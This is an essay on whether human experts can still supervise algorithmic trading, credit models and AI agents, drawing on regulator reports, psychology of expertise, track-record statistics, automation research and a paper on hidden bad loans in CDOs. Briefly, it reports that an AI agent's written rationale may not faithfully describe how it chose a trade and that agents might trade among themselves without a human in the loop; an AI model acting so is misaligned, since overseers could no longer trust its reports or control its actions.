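# Whether financial experts can keep pace with automated decision-making

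## What experts are asked to judge, and the claim that they no longer can

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. This makes up a large part of the activity on modern exchanges. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, estimates that it accounts for about 75% of transactions on Dutch trading venues (Regulation Tomorrow, *AFM publishes Market Watch on algorithmic trading*, 2023). Lenders also use statistical models to score credit applicants.

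Firms appoint people to test these programs, set limits on them, monitor them and switch them off, and rely on those people to recognise bad decisions. Regulators, practitioners and outside critics disagree about whether experts can still do this. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several different judgements as one.

### How an automated trade comes about

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, the exchange's running list of orders to buy and sell one instrument. Each entry has a price and a quantity. Suppose the highest bid for a share is 99.98 euros and the lowest offer to sell is 100.02. An order to buy at 100.02 matches that offer and becomes a trade. No one is offering to sell at 99.99, so an order to buy at that price joins the list, where its owner can change or cancel it.

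Some of the programs that send such orders are execution algorithms, which carry out a decision somebody has made elsewhere. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, the program spreads the sale over the day so that the fund does not push the price down. A trading algorithm also makes the investment decision.

The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes how trading algorithms work. In 2022 the regulator questioned and interviewed four firms that trade with their own money at high frequency, and whose profit depends on reacting within microseconds or milliseconds. A data feed supplies the state of the order book and the prices of related products. The program turns these into "features", numbers such as the quantity on offer, the recent price trend, the volatility and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. A model combines the features into a theoretical price,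 a forecast of what the instrument will be worth a moment later. In the AFM's simplified diagram, the program buys if the theoretical price is above the current price. The forecast changes constantly, and the program amends or cancels its standing orders to match. The process doesn't use company accounts or economic analysis.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) lists several controls on the program: approval procedures, position limits, audit logs, monitoring and emergency stops. The AFM notes that EU law requires firms to have specific risk controls for algorithmic trading. One common control is the kill switch, which cancels a system's orders and stops it from trading. Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which automatically halt or pause trading after a large price move. All of these depend on people. Traders and data analysts choose the features, risk managers set the limits,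 staff watch the screens, and compliance officers look for market abuse.

### What a person can read in the program

Programs differ in how much a person can learn by inspecting them. In the simplest case, experienced traders write the rule themselves. The AFM gives the example of a rule that buys if the price has risen by more than 1% over the past ten seconds, on the assumption that it will keep rising. Anyone who can read the rule knows why the program sent an order and can question whether the rule is sound.

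Now the firm replaces the rule with a model that it has trained on past data, and leaves the rest of the program alone. The AFM's example is a logistic regression with 1,000 features. This is a formula that multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the price will rise:

P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀))

The rule "if the forecast is up, buy" has not changed, and analysts can still read every weight. But the reason for any one order is now a sum of a thousand terms, many of them combinations of market variables. Analysts can add a feature because it improves the forecast, without knowing why it does. The firms also update the weights regularly, so a model that someone studied last month may behave differently today.

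Among the firms in the AFM's sample, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for shares and futures had a learned component. The models ranged from regressions to neural networks, which feed many layers of weighted sums into one another and whose individual weights mean little to a reader. The AFM warns that its sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general and that its findings may soon be out of date. It found no firm using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best. The programmer supplies the possible actions but does not know in advance which one the program will take.

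An AI agent is a system built on a learned model that carries out a chain of actions with authority delegated to it. Gong describes agents that gather news and prices, work through intermediate steps and produce a trade proposal with a confidence score, a risk estimate and a written explanation. A supervisor therefore has more to read than with the regression, and it is in plain language. But the explanation may not faithfully describe how the system arrived at the proposal, so it can be easier to follow than a thousand weights and still tell the supervisor less about what caused the trade.

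Gong's paper is a conceptual framework and does not measure how many firms use agents. He expects supervised agents with narrow powers to be the norm in the near term. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, points to modest uses so far. About half already used AI or intended to within a year, mainly to analyse data and process information. Proprietary traders also used it to forecast prices and improve their strategies.

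### Five tasks for the expert

"Human oversight" covers at least five different jobs:

- Approving a system before use. The expert has test results, documentation and usually some weeks.
- Approving single decisions. The expert sees one proposed trade or loan and accepts it, rejects it or overrides it, which means replacing the machine's decision with their own.
- Watching the system run, with attention to its orders, its positions and its profit or loss.
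- Stopping it, by hand or with a kill switch.
- Reviewing what it did afterwards, whether as a routine check or because something went wrong.

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. High-frequency trading cannot have a human in the loop, because waiting for a person to approve each order would remove the speed on which the firm's profits depend. Slower decisions, such as making a large loan or changing a pension fund's portfolio, allow either arrangement. The AFM's *Public summary AI in capital markets* identifies a risk that increasingly autonomous agents find ways to trade with one another without a human in the loop.

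The tasks call for different skills, and being good at one is little evidence of being good at the others. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) makes heavy demands on several of them. Jonathan Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the British financial system. He wants firms to test trading systems built on neural networks in simulated markets alongside other programs, hold them within tight loss limits, watch constantly for erratic behaviour, and keep testing after launch because the systems may change. If a system still misbehaves, he holds the manager responsible, just as on a human trading desk.

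### Time, comprehension and verification

Experts can fail at these tasks for three separate reasons: the decision takes effect before anyone can react, nobody can explain why the system made it, or nobody can tell whether it was good.

In an invented example, a trading algorithm buys 2,000 shares at 100.02 euros. A second later, the mid-point between the best bid and the best offer has fallen to 99.95, which leaves a paper loss of 140 euros. The trader in charge sees the purchase on her screen only after it is complete. Measured by time, she has failed to keep pace, and no amount of expertise would have helped her.

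The next morning she opens the log. If the program used the traders' hand-written rule, she finds that the price had risen by more than 1% in ten seconds, and she fully understands the order. If it used the regression, she can confirm that the forecast was "up" and list the largest terms in the sum, but she cannot give a reason that a colleague could assess. She passes on comprehension only with the rule-based program, even though the order, the price and the loss were identical in both cases.

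The loss does not show whether the trade was a good one. If the model predicts the direction of the price correctly 52% of the time and its gains and losses are equal in size, it makes money before costs but still loses on 48 trades in every 100, compared with 50 for a worthless model. The trader cannot distinguish the two from one bad trade, or even from a hundred trades, because over 100 trades chance alone typically shifts the success rate by about five percentage points, more than twice the model's real advantage. Over 10,000 trades the typical shift is half a point, so an advantage of two points stands out. With enough trades, the trader can therefore verify the regression without understanding it. She can also understand the hand-written rule perfectly and still be unable to tell whether this one purchase was wise.

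That arithmetic assumes that the trades are independent and that the market keeps behaving as it did. Neither assumption is safe, and when they fail, a model also becomes harder to verify without understanding it. Hall illustrates this with a well-known result from image recognition. Researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then classified it as a gibbon with great confidence. A small change in market prices might similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". People can see that the picture still shows a panda, but they have no such check on a pattern of prices, and Hall thinks it would be extremely difficult for them to tell a model's error from real information that they cannot interpret.

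Deliberate deception raises a similar problem. A rival might push the program's forecast upwards by placing buy orders that it means to cancel, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. The imbalance between buy and sell orders may enter a model through ten different combinations of features, and the AFM points out that the harm could then go unnoticed for longer. Our trader cannot tell from the 140-euro loss alone whether it was ordinary bad luck or the work of a spoofer.

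Having more time does not remove the other limits on experts' judgment. If an AI agent proposes the same purchase and waits for approval, the trader has an hour and a written rationale, but she still has to decide whether the rationale reflects how the agent chose the purchase and whether the purchase is sound. A loan officer can spend a week on one application, but it may take years to learn whether the borrower repays, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

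### The strong claim, the weak claim and the reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularized the strong form of the claim, in the Guardian in 2023 and many times since. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, an interview with Edwards (2024) for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he argued that people have invented every financial instrument so far, but that AI could produce "financial devices that no human being is capable of understanding, let alone regulating".

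He had made the same case to central bankers at the Innovation Summit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on 7 May 2024, according to BIS's *Yuval Noah Harari* page. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024) reported Harari's guess that perhaps 1% of people really understand the financial system today, and his argument that AI might make it so complicated that the number falls to zero. He argued that no president, minister or central banker could then explain a financial decision, and voters could hold nobody to account for it. In a 2026 interview with The Economist, carried by the Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he compared people's likely position in ten years to that of cows and chickens, whose lives depend on a financial system they do not know exists. The economist Markus Brunnermeier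 uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a less extreme relation of this kind, in which one party can anticipate the other's responses while the other systematically misreads the first.

Harari's warning is a forecast supported by analogies, and he does not name an existing instrument that experts have tried and failed to understand. It concerns only whether experts can understand financial products, not how quickly those products trade. The programs that the AFM examined in 2022 were very different from those in his scenario. They traded familiar instruments and could only send, amend or cancel orders, as their programmers had specified in advance. Central bankers have been more guarded than Harari. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets then.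 Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that by June 2026 the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden was arguing that AI agents could amplify volatility and might require changes to regulation.

A weaker claim, that experts can judge systems but not single decisions, is easier to defend. The firms in the AFM's sample took a similar view, and it did not worry them. They argued that anyone assessing an algorithm should look at its orders, transactions and cancellations, and that how it arrives at them does not matter. The calculation with 10,000 trades partly supports them. But the AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to have disrupted a market, somebody has to explain its behaviour to establish whether the trading was legitimate. Good average results do not establish whether particular orders were legitimate.

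Experts' judgments of whole systems are also less reliable than the weak claim suggests. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had Nobel laureates among its founders, and its staff understood its quantitative methods very well. It still almost collapsed in 1998, after financial crises in Asia and Russia, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Hall notes that the data behind the fund's risk calculations did not reach back to the volatile markets of 1987. The experts had therefore verified their system against a period that was too calm.

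Explanation tools help only partly. They produce a simplified picture of a complex model, but Hall objects that the same picture can fit several subtly different models, so a manager who approves it may not know which one is running. Hall mentions a more cautious practice, in which firms use deep learning to discover trading signals and then build those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. An expert can read these programs before approving them, though they may perform less well.

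The contrary view rejects the standard that both claims share. Nobody has ever understood the whole of a large bank or a stock market, and people have run them for centuries by dividing the work and checking one another. Hall thinks of a market as a system for processing information, in which each trader has a limited view but the market as a whole does better than any of them. Harari accepts a version of this argument. The Sociable reported that his remedy is to build good institutions. According to Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he told an interviewer in 2026 that humans came to dominate the planet by building bureaucracies.

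It is a good argument against demanding that any one person understand everything, but it applies to learned models only if the models differ from one another and somebody understands each part. Hall believes that the limits of individual traders make markets more resilient because different people make different mistakes, and he suspects that firms will in time converge on similar models and lose that protection. Gong likewise expects the danger to depend less on how capable each system is than on how alike the systems are and how closely they react to the same signals. As for understanding the parts, no one in a traditional bank understands the whole, but an auditor with a question about mortgages knows to ask the head of mortgages, who can explain them. There may be no one who can explain to the auditor the parts of a model with a thousand shifting weights.

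## Theory: when expert judgement can be trusted, and how automation wears it down

Much of what supervisors do is intuitive. A position looks too large for the time of day, or a loan application feels wrong, and the expert reacts before working out why. Two schools of psychology long disagreed about how far to trust such reactions. Kahneman, a leading member of one, had spent much of his career on experiments that showed intuition going wrong, while Klein, a leading member of the other, had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were usually good. They tried to settle the matter in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and found to their surprise that they mostly agreed.

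### Two conditions for skilled intuition

They treat intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Their examples include nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular cases. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

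Recognition of this kind needs an environment with stable relationships between cues and later events, which Kahneman and Klein call high validity. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good bets pay off over time even though a skilled player loses many hands. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

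An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. People without skill also have intuitions, and they cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether they have recognised a pattern or guessed.

### Stocks, loans and trading programs

Kahneman and Klein regard forecasting individual share prices as close to a "zero-validity" task, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, investors would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Investors therefore cannot learn to make these forecasts through practice, but a lucky run can persuade them that they have the skill. Financial analysts may still be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially. But this does not enable them to tell whether its shares are cheap, and neither they nor their employers can easily see the limits of their skill.

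Zero is an approximation. Order books must contain some regularities, because the high-frequency firms that the AFM questioned make their living by forecasting prices a moment ahead. These regularities are weak, and a statistical model is more likely than a person to find weak cues. It also applies them the same way every time, whereas people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

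Credit approval has more validity than stock picking, since a borrower's debts and payment history help predict default. But bad loans are hard to pick out because few borrowers default. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should replace human judgment in personal lending. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, the experts' judgments were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Most of the studies came from medicine and clinical psychology, so they support the case for automated lending only indirectly.

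Credit approval does worse on feedback, which is slow and leaves out refused applicants. An officer who wrongly distrusts one kind of applicant and refuses them all never sees one repay. Feedback can also make a mistaken judgement look right. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict typhoid. Because he did not wash his hands, he infected patients and made his predictions come true. Similarly, a lender might charge a distrusted borrower so much interest that he defaults.

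Supervising a trading program involves a mixture of tasks. Some faults have clear signs and quick feedback, such as a program that repeatedly sends the same order. A trader who had dealt with fifty such faults might recognise the next one as a fire commander recognises a weak floor. Few traders will see fifty, because firms repair known faults and build alarms for them. A single purchase, by contrast, gives the trader almost no valid cues. She can learn more from the record of a whole strategy, but the wait for that record varies greatly between strategies.

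### How long a track record has to be

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that excess return. Suppose a strategy earns an average excess return of *m* a year with a volatility of *v*, so that its annual Sharpe ratio *S* is *m*/*v*. Over *T* years, luck typically moves the measured average away from the true one by *v*/√*T*. This quantity is the standard error. Dividing the average by it gives the t-statistic:

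t ≈ m / (v/√T) = S × √T

Researchers conventionally take a t-statistic of about 2 as evidence of a real effect, because a worthless strategy would produce one at least that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. Reaching 2 takes (2/*S*)² years, which is 16 years at a ratio of 0.5 and three months at a ratio of 4.

Even these times are optimistic, because 16 years only gives the slower strategy an *expected* t-statistic of 2, and the measured value will fall below that about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the expected value has to be about 2.84, which takes about twice as long.

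| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of passing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months |

Ratios as high as 4 do occur. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, studied two years of trading in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and found that the median high-frequency firm had an annual ratio of 4.3. At that ratio, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 in about eleven weeks. The estimate depends on the sample and the measure. An August 2012 draft of *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, by the same economists, reported an average of 9.2 from a single month. Ratios for slower investments are much less certain. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% confidence interval of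 0.37 to 1.64 for the US stock market, even with ten years of data, from 2011 to 2020.

The ordinary performance of a fast system is therefore much easier to judge than that of a slow investor. A supervisor can know within a few months whether a program makes money, even without being able to explain a single order. Pension fund trustees may retire before they know the same about a manager, even if the manager explains every purchase. They also have to wait longer to notice a decline. If a ratio of 4 drops to zero, it takes about three months to distinguish the change from luck, compared with 16 years for a drop from 0.5.

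In practice, the formula is limited by its assumption that one period's return carries no information about the next. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that analysts cannot in general turn a monthly ratio into an annual one by multiplying it by the square root of 12, which is the same scaling the formula uses. The formula also doesn't account for selection. A firm that tests a hundred worthless models can expect two or three of them to show profits with a t-statistic above 2, and those are the models it will want to use. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls the inferences that investors draw from these ratios "routinely flawed".

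### Rare losses and rare crises

A short record is least informative about rare losses. Suppose a program earns 0.1% of its capital on an average day, with a daily volatility of 0.4%. Over a year of 252 trading days, its Sharpe ratio is about 4. But it also has a flaw that wipes out all its capital in a single day, on average once every four years. If the firm withdraws profits as it earns them, they come to roughly 25% of capital a year, or about 100% over four years, so the program makes nothing in the long run. A three-month test has a 94% chance of missing the flaw, in which case the program looks excellent.

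More trades do not solve the problem, because even if the program sends a million orders in three months, the flaw has had only three months in which to appear. If disasters strike at random and at a constant rate, three months without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only those that happen more often than about once a month. To rule out a disaster that strikes once in ten years, the firm would need thirty years without one. Statisticians can widen the standard error for strategies with occasional large losses, and *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a formula for it. But they have to estimate the adjustment from the same record, which shows little sign of danger before the first disaster.

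Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, make a similar argument about the whole financial system. They calculate from an International Monetary Fund crisis database that a typical OECD country has one crisis every 43 years. Crises also differ from one another, partly because banks and regulators learn from each one and tend not to repeat exactly the same mistakes. They argue that a machine with all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the crisis that followed, because that crisis ran through American mortgages, New York investment banks, an insurer's London subsidiary and European municipalities, which nobody had connected.

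More data from calm periods would not help much, because people behave differently under stress. Firms that normally trade independently run into the same risk limits and start selling together. Daníelsson and colleagues call this endogenous risk, which market participants create through their own reactions. They expect machines to do well at routine supervision, where many cases are similar, and badly at preventing crises.

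People are in much the same position by Kahneman and Klein's standard. A forty-year career covers about one crisis in a given country, which is far too little practice to develop skilled intuition, and the next crisis may have different warning signs.

Daníelsson and colleagues accept that people also miss dangers nobody has thought of, but they expect people to respond better once one appears, because they can reason from history and theory. In 1914, after the assassination in Sarajevo, the authorities faced a financial crisis without knowing how the world's institutions were connected. They responded appropriately by drawing on earlier banking troubles and experience from other fields. This deliberate reasoning does not depend on trained intuition, so the lack of practice does not rule it out.

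The evidence for this human advantage is thin, however. It consists mainly of one success, chosen in hindsight, and the paper also describes failures. In the Great Depression the Federal Reserve worried about inflation and ignored falling prices and failing banks. Central banks before 2007 neglected financial stability. No test in the paper compares people and machines in the same unfamiliar crisis. The argument also dates from 2019 and concerns systems that learn from records of past events. An AI agent built on a language model can also read histories of 1914, so the contrast with people needs newer evidence. Even if officials reason well when they have time to confer, that is little help to a trader whose program is losing money every second.

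### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can erode the expert's skill, which we have so far taken as given. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated normal operation and expected a person to take over when something went wrong.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate. On a trading desk, the program handles liquid shares on ordinary days, while the trader handles instruments that nobody wants to buy, broken data feeds and markets that have just reopened after a halt. These are the hardest cases, and the trader no longer gets the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

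Lack of practice harms both physical and mental skills. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. An expert who has only watched for some years may perform like a beginner, and will then struggle to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of her own clumsy control. Our trader would have the same difficulty if she had to sell a large position by hand. If she sold too quickly and the price fell, she could not tell whether bad news or her own orders had caused the fall.

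Knowledge of how the system behaves also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practical experience. She worried that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. A trading desk that automated fifteen years ago may now be losing the last people who traded by hand.

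The operator also has to know what is happening at the moment of takeover. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A trader whose program has just stopped doesn't have that time. She needs to know what the program holds, which orders are still open and which positions were meant to offset one another, and she must act before she has worked this out.

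Operators cannot realistically solve this by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention either, since they can copy down numbers without taking them in. Later experiments have studied automation bias, the related tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

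Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the system no longer can. Suppose a program hedges every losing position with another trade. The desk's profit stays steady while its total holdings grow, and a trader who watches only the profit sees nothing unusual until the hedges fail.

The most serious difficulty is that the firm installed the program because it makes these decisions better than the trader, and then asked her to check them. Bainbridge concluded that no operator can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because the computer works faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A trader can use the Sharpe ratio to judge a high-frequency strategy in this way after a few months, but she can't use it to judge the order that the program is about to send.

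One advantage of trading over flying is that a firm can usually stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A kill switch that triggers automatically at a loss limit follows this advice. But cancelling orders does not remove the positions a firm already holds. A firm with few open positions can stop at little cost, while one with a large, half-hedged portfolio still needs someone who can trade out of it.

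Her remedies carry over to finance fairly well. Operators could run the process by hand briefly each shift or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined. Designers could also make the computer use methods and decide at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Hall describes firms making a similar trade-off when they turn the discoveries of deep learning into simpler trading programs. All this costs money. Bainbridge observed that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice, but a firm that has gone years without an incident will find that budget hard to defend.

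Training can also teach the wrong thing. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the discipline of designing work around people. Its practitioners tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it.

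Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance, process control and flying, none of which involved traders. Besides monitoring, many people on a modern trading desk design features, retrain models and investigate odd results, which keeps some of their knowledge fresh. But this work does not give them practice in trading by hand, so the extent of the loss depends on which skill an emergency requires.

### A model of fading judgment

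*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models this loss of skill mathematically in a financial market. Investment managers in the model can rely on AI forecasts or on their own judgment. The AI systems share some errors, whereas people's errors are independent. Each manager gives the AI a weight *d* between 0 and 1, which rises when the AI seems more accurate than the manager. The weight also rises when other managers rely on AI, because a manager who departs from the crowd and loses money may also lose their job.

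Reliance then makes the manager's own judgment less precise. If σ² is the variance of his errors, so that a larger value means worse judgment, it grows from one period to the next as follows:

σ²(t+1) = σ²(t) × (1 + κd)

Here κ is the speed at which skill decays. A second mechanism makes the AI look better than it is. Many investors trade on its forecasts, their trades move prices, and prices feed back into the value of the assets, so the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. Meng and Chen call the result a "competence illusion". As managers rely more on the AI, their own judgment gets worse, which widens the gap in apparent performance that persuaded them to rely on it.

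As the career pressure to conform increases, the market can tip suddenly from varied methods to near-universal use of AI. If κ is zero, it tips back as soon as the pressure falls below the level at which it tipped. The main result is that if κ is positive, the pressure has to fall further, because managers' own judgment has worsened while they relied on AI. In the simulation, the market took about 8 years to converge on AI and more than 15 to return.

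Meng and Chen prove that models of this class cannot produce such a delay unless something damages the alternative to AI while AI dominates. Losing skill or institutional knowledge would cause such damage. Their proof shows what follows if skill decays, but it doesn't establish whether skill does decay.

The speed of the decay depends on an approximation. The simulation runs in daily steps and sets κ at 0.02, which Meng and Chen attribute to the "cognitive literature". Taken literally, the equation implies that the error variance of a manager who relies half on AI grows by 1% a day, or about twelvefold in a year. Meng and Chen derive this equation from a fuller one in which managers forget but also learn from the independent work they still do. In the fuller version, the decline levels off, and a manager who keeps up half of his independent work ends with half the precision (the inverse of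 the error variance) of one who keeps up all of it. The shorter equation leaves out the new learning, so the decline never stops.

The paper also reports its simulation inconsistently. It describes σ as falling to a floor of 0.01 in one place and rising about sixfold in another, but only a rise would mean that people had become less skilled.

Meng and Chen's evidence comes from the quarterly reports in which large investment managers disclose their American shareholdings. They score the similarity of portfolios from 0 (no common holdings) to 1 (identical proportions). The average score rose from 0.089 in the years up to 2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022, and the overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. The growth of a few very large companies and of index investing could produce the same pattern, and Meng and Chen try to allow for both. They describe their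 case that AI caused the convergence as suggestive.

Even if AI did make portfolios more similar, that similarity does not show that anyone has lost skill. Managers with undiminished judgment might hold the same shares because they have chosen to follow the same signals. The study's nearest measure of dependency is an index of the language about AI and human judgment in investment advisers' regulatory brochures. Its model generated both the detailed figures for intraday price moves during crashes and the finding that a 70% cap on reliance would reduce volatility by 26%. The study uses that finding to support minimum human oversight, which it proposes alongside override tests and quarterly "fire drills".

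Meng and Chen acknowledge that they have not separated lost skill from sensible delegation. They suggest studying episodes in which an AI tool suddenly becomes unavailable, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and measuring how quickly people's forecasts recover. Managers who had merely stopped paying attention should regain their accuracy quickly, while those who had lost the skill should take much longer.

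## Theory: decisions that the people affected cannot check

An expert who has kept all her skills may still face a decision she has no practical way to check. After the 2008 financial crisis, three computer scientists and the economist Markus Brunnermeier, all at Princeton, described such a case in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2010). They argued that a seller can hide bad loans in a set of financial products so well that finding them would take more computing time than any buyer has, even one who knows the terms of every contract and the correct odds of default. Their model does not involve AI.

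### How a seller can hide bad loans

The products are collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans and divide the income into layers called tranches. In a simplified account under the same title, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) imagine a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells a senior tranche, which receives the first $80 million of income, and keeps the junior tranche, which receives the rest.

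The bank knows its borrowers better than the buyer does, but the senior tranche protects her. If defaults are independent and 15% of borrowers default instead of 10%, the expected value of the whole pool falls by $5 million, while that of the senior tranche falls by only about $150,000. The tranche still protects her even though its chance of full payment at the higher default rate is about 93%, not 99.9% as the article states.

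Economists call bad assets that only the seller can recognise "lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who fear lemons offer less, and owners of good assets may then refuse to sell. Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a single CDO largely solves this problem, because a bank that keeps the risky tranche signals its confidence in the loans.

A large bank has too many loans for one CDO and must decide which loans go into which CDO. Suppose it has 1,000 classes of loans, sorted by region and credit score, with 100 loans in each. It builds 1,000 CDOs, each from 100 loans of different classes. A good loan defaults half the time, an unrealistic rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. Each CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default. The expected number of defaults is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so about one CDO in 1,000 fails.

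Now suppose that 40 of the classes are lemons, whose loans always default, and that only the bank knows which they are. If it spreads the 4,000 bad loans evenly, four to a CDO, about three of the 1,000 CDOs fail. But it could instead put one loan from every lemon class into each of 100 CDOs. Each of those CDOs then has 40 certain defaults and can expect another 30 from its other 60 loans, so about 88 of the 100 fail. The bank collects the same price as before and pays out on about 85 fewer CDOs. It can do this even if it publishes a list of which classes went into which CDO.

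Arora and colleagues call the doctored group a "boobytrap". To find one by brute force, a buyer who knew that there were 40 lemon classes would have to examine every possible set of 40 out of 1,000, and the number of such sets has 72 digits. But a buyer who compares CDOs in pairs will notice this particular trap at once, because two honest CDOs share about 10 classes on average, while two from the trap share about 44.

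A surplus of lemons is easier to mistake for chance in a larger pool, because the seller needs a smaller share of them. The failure limit is a fixed number of standard deviations above the expected number of defaults, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the pool's size. To raise the expected number of defaults to the limit, the seller needs 30 lemons in a pool of 100 (30%), but only 300 in a pool of 10,000 (3%). Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which a small bloc votes together and everyone else votes at random, so the bloc can often decide the result.

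### The assumption behind the result

The loans and CDOs can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each class of loans, a dot for each CDO, and a line connecting each CDO to every class it contains a loan from. The trap is a group of classes and CDOs with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call the search for such a group the densest subgraph problem.

The result assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random diagram from one in which somebody has planted a dense group. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. In a longer version of the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) give the conditions under which they think this holds. Suppose there are M CDOs with D loans each, drawn from N classes, and a trap of m CDOs with d extra loans each from 2n lemon classes. One condition is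 that, as the market grows, the left side of this expression becomes negligible beside the right:

(md²/n)² ≪ MD²/N

In the small example, the left side is 64 million and the right side is 10,000.

Nobody has proved the assumption. It is more specialised than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Mike Trick, an operations researcher, observed that computers often solve problems that are hard in the worst case. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* passed on his point and replied that the assumption concerns random diagrams rather than worst cases. Cryptographers have proposed a code that relies on a similar assumption. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a better search algorithm would still reduce the damage a seller could hide.

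They measure that damage by the "lemon cost", the fall in a portfolio's expected value when lemons are most numerous and the seller places them to his own advantage. The table applies their formulas to a market with 100,000 classes and 10,000 CDOs of 10,000 loans each. A value of 1 equals the lemon cost when the bank sells its loans without a CDO. The formulas leave out constants, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

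| Contract | Buyer can rule out a trap | Buyer cannot rule out a trap |
|---|---|---|
| CDO that pays all or nothing | N/(M√D) = 0.1 | √(N/M) ≈ 3 |
| CDO whose senior tranche loses value gradually | N/(MD) = 0.001 | √(N/(MD)) ≈ 0.03 |

All-or-nothing CDOs can therefore leave buyers worse off than if CDOs did not exist. Ordinary CDOs are still better than selling the loans directly, though by less than the standard theory predicts. The claim that derivatives can amplify the lemon problem depends on a sharp threshold. Arora and colleagues argue that this threshold is realistic because even a small loss on a senior tranche can lead to a credit downgrade or a lawsuit. The danger is greatest in all-or-nothing CDOs built from other CDOs, which can lose almost all their value.

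Honest sellers suffer too, because they cannot prove that their portfolios contain no trap. In one calculation with all-or-nothing CDOs, if buyers can rule out a trap, a seller with an average number of lemons gives up 2.3% of the value of a lemon-free portfolio. If buyers cannot rule one out, he gives up 8.5%, more than the 6.2% he would give up without a CDO.

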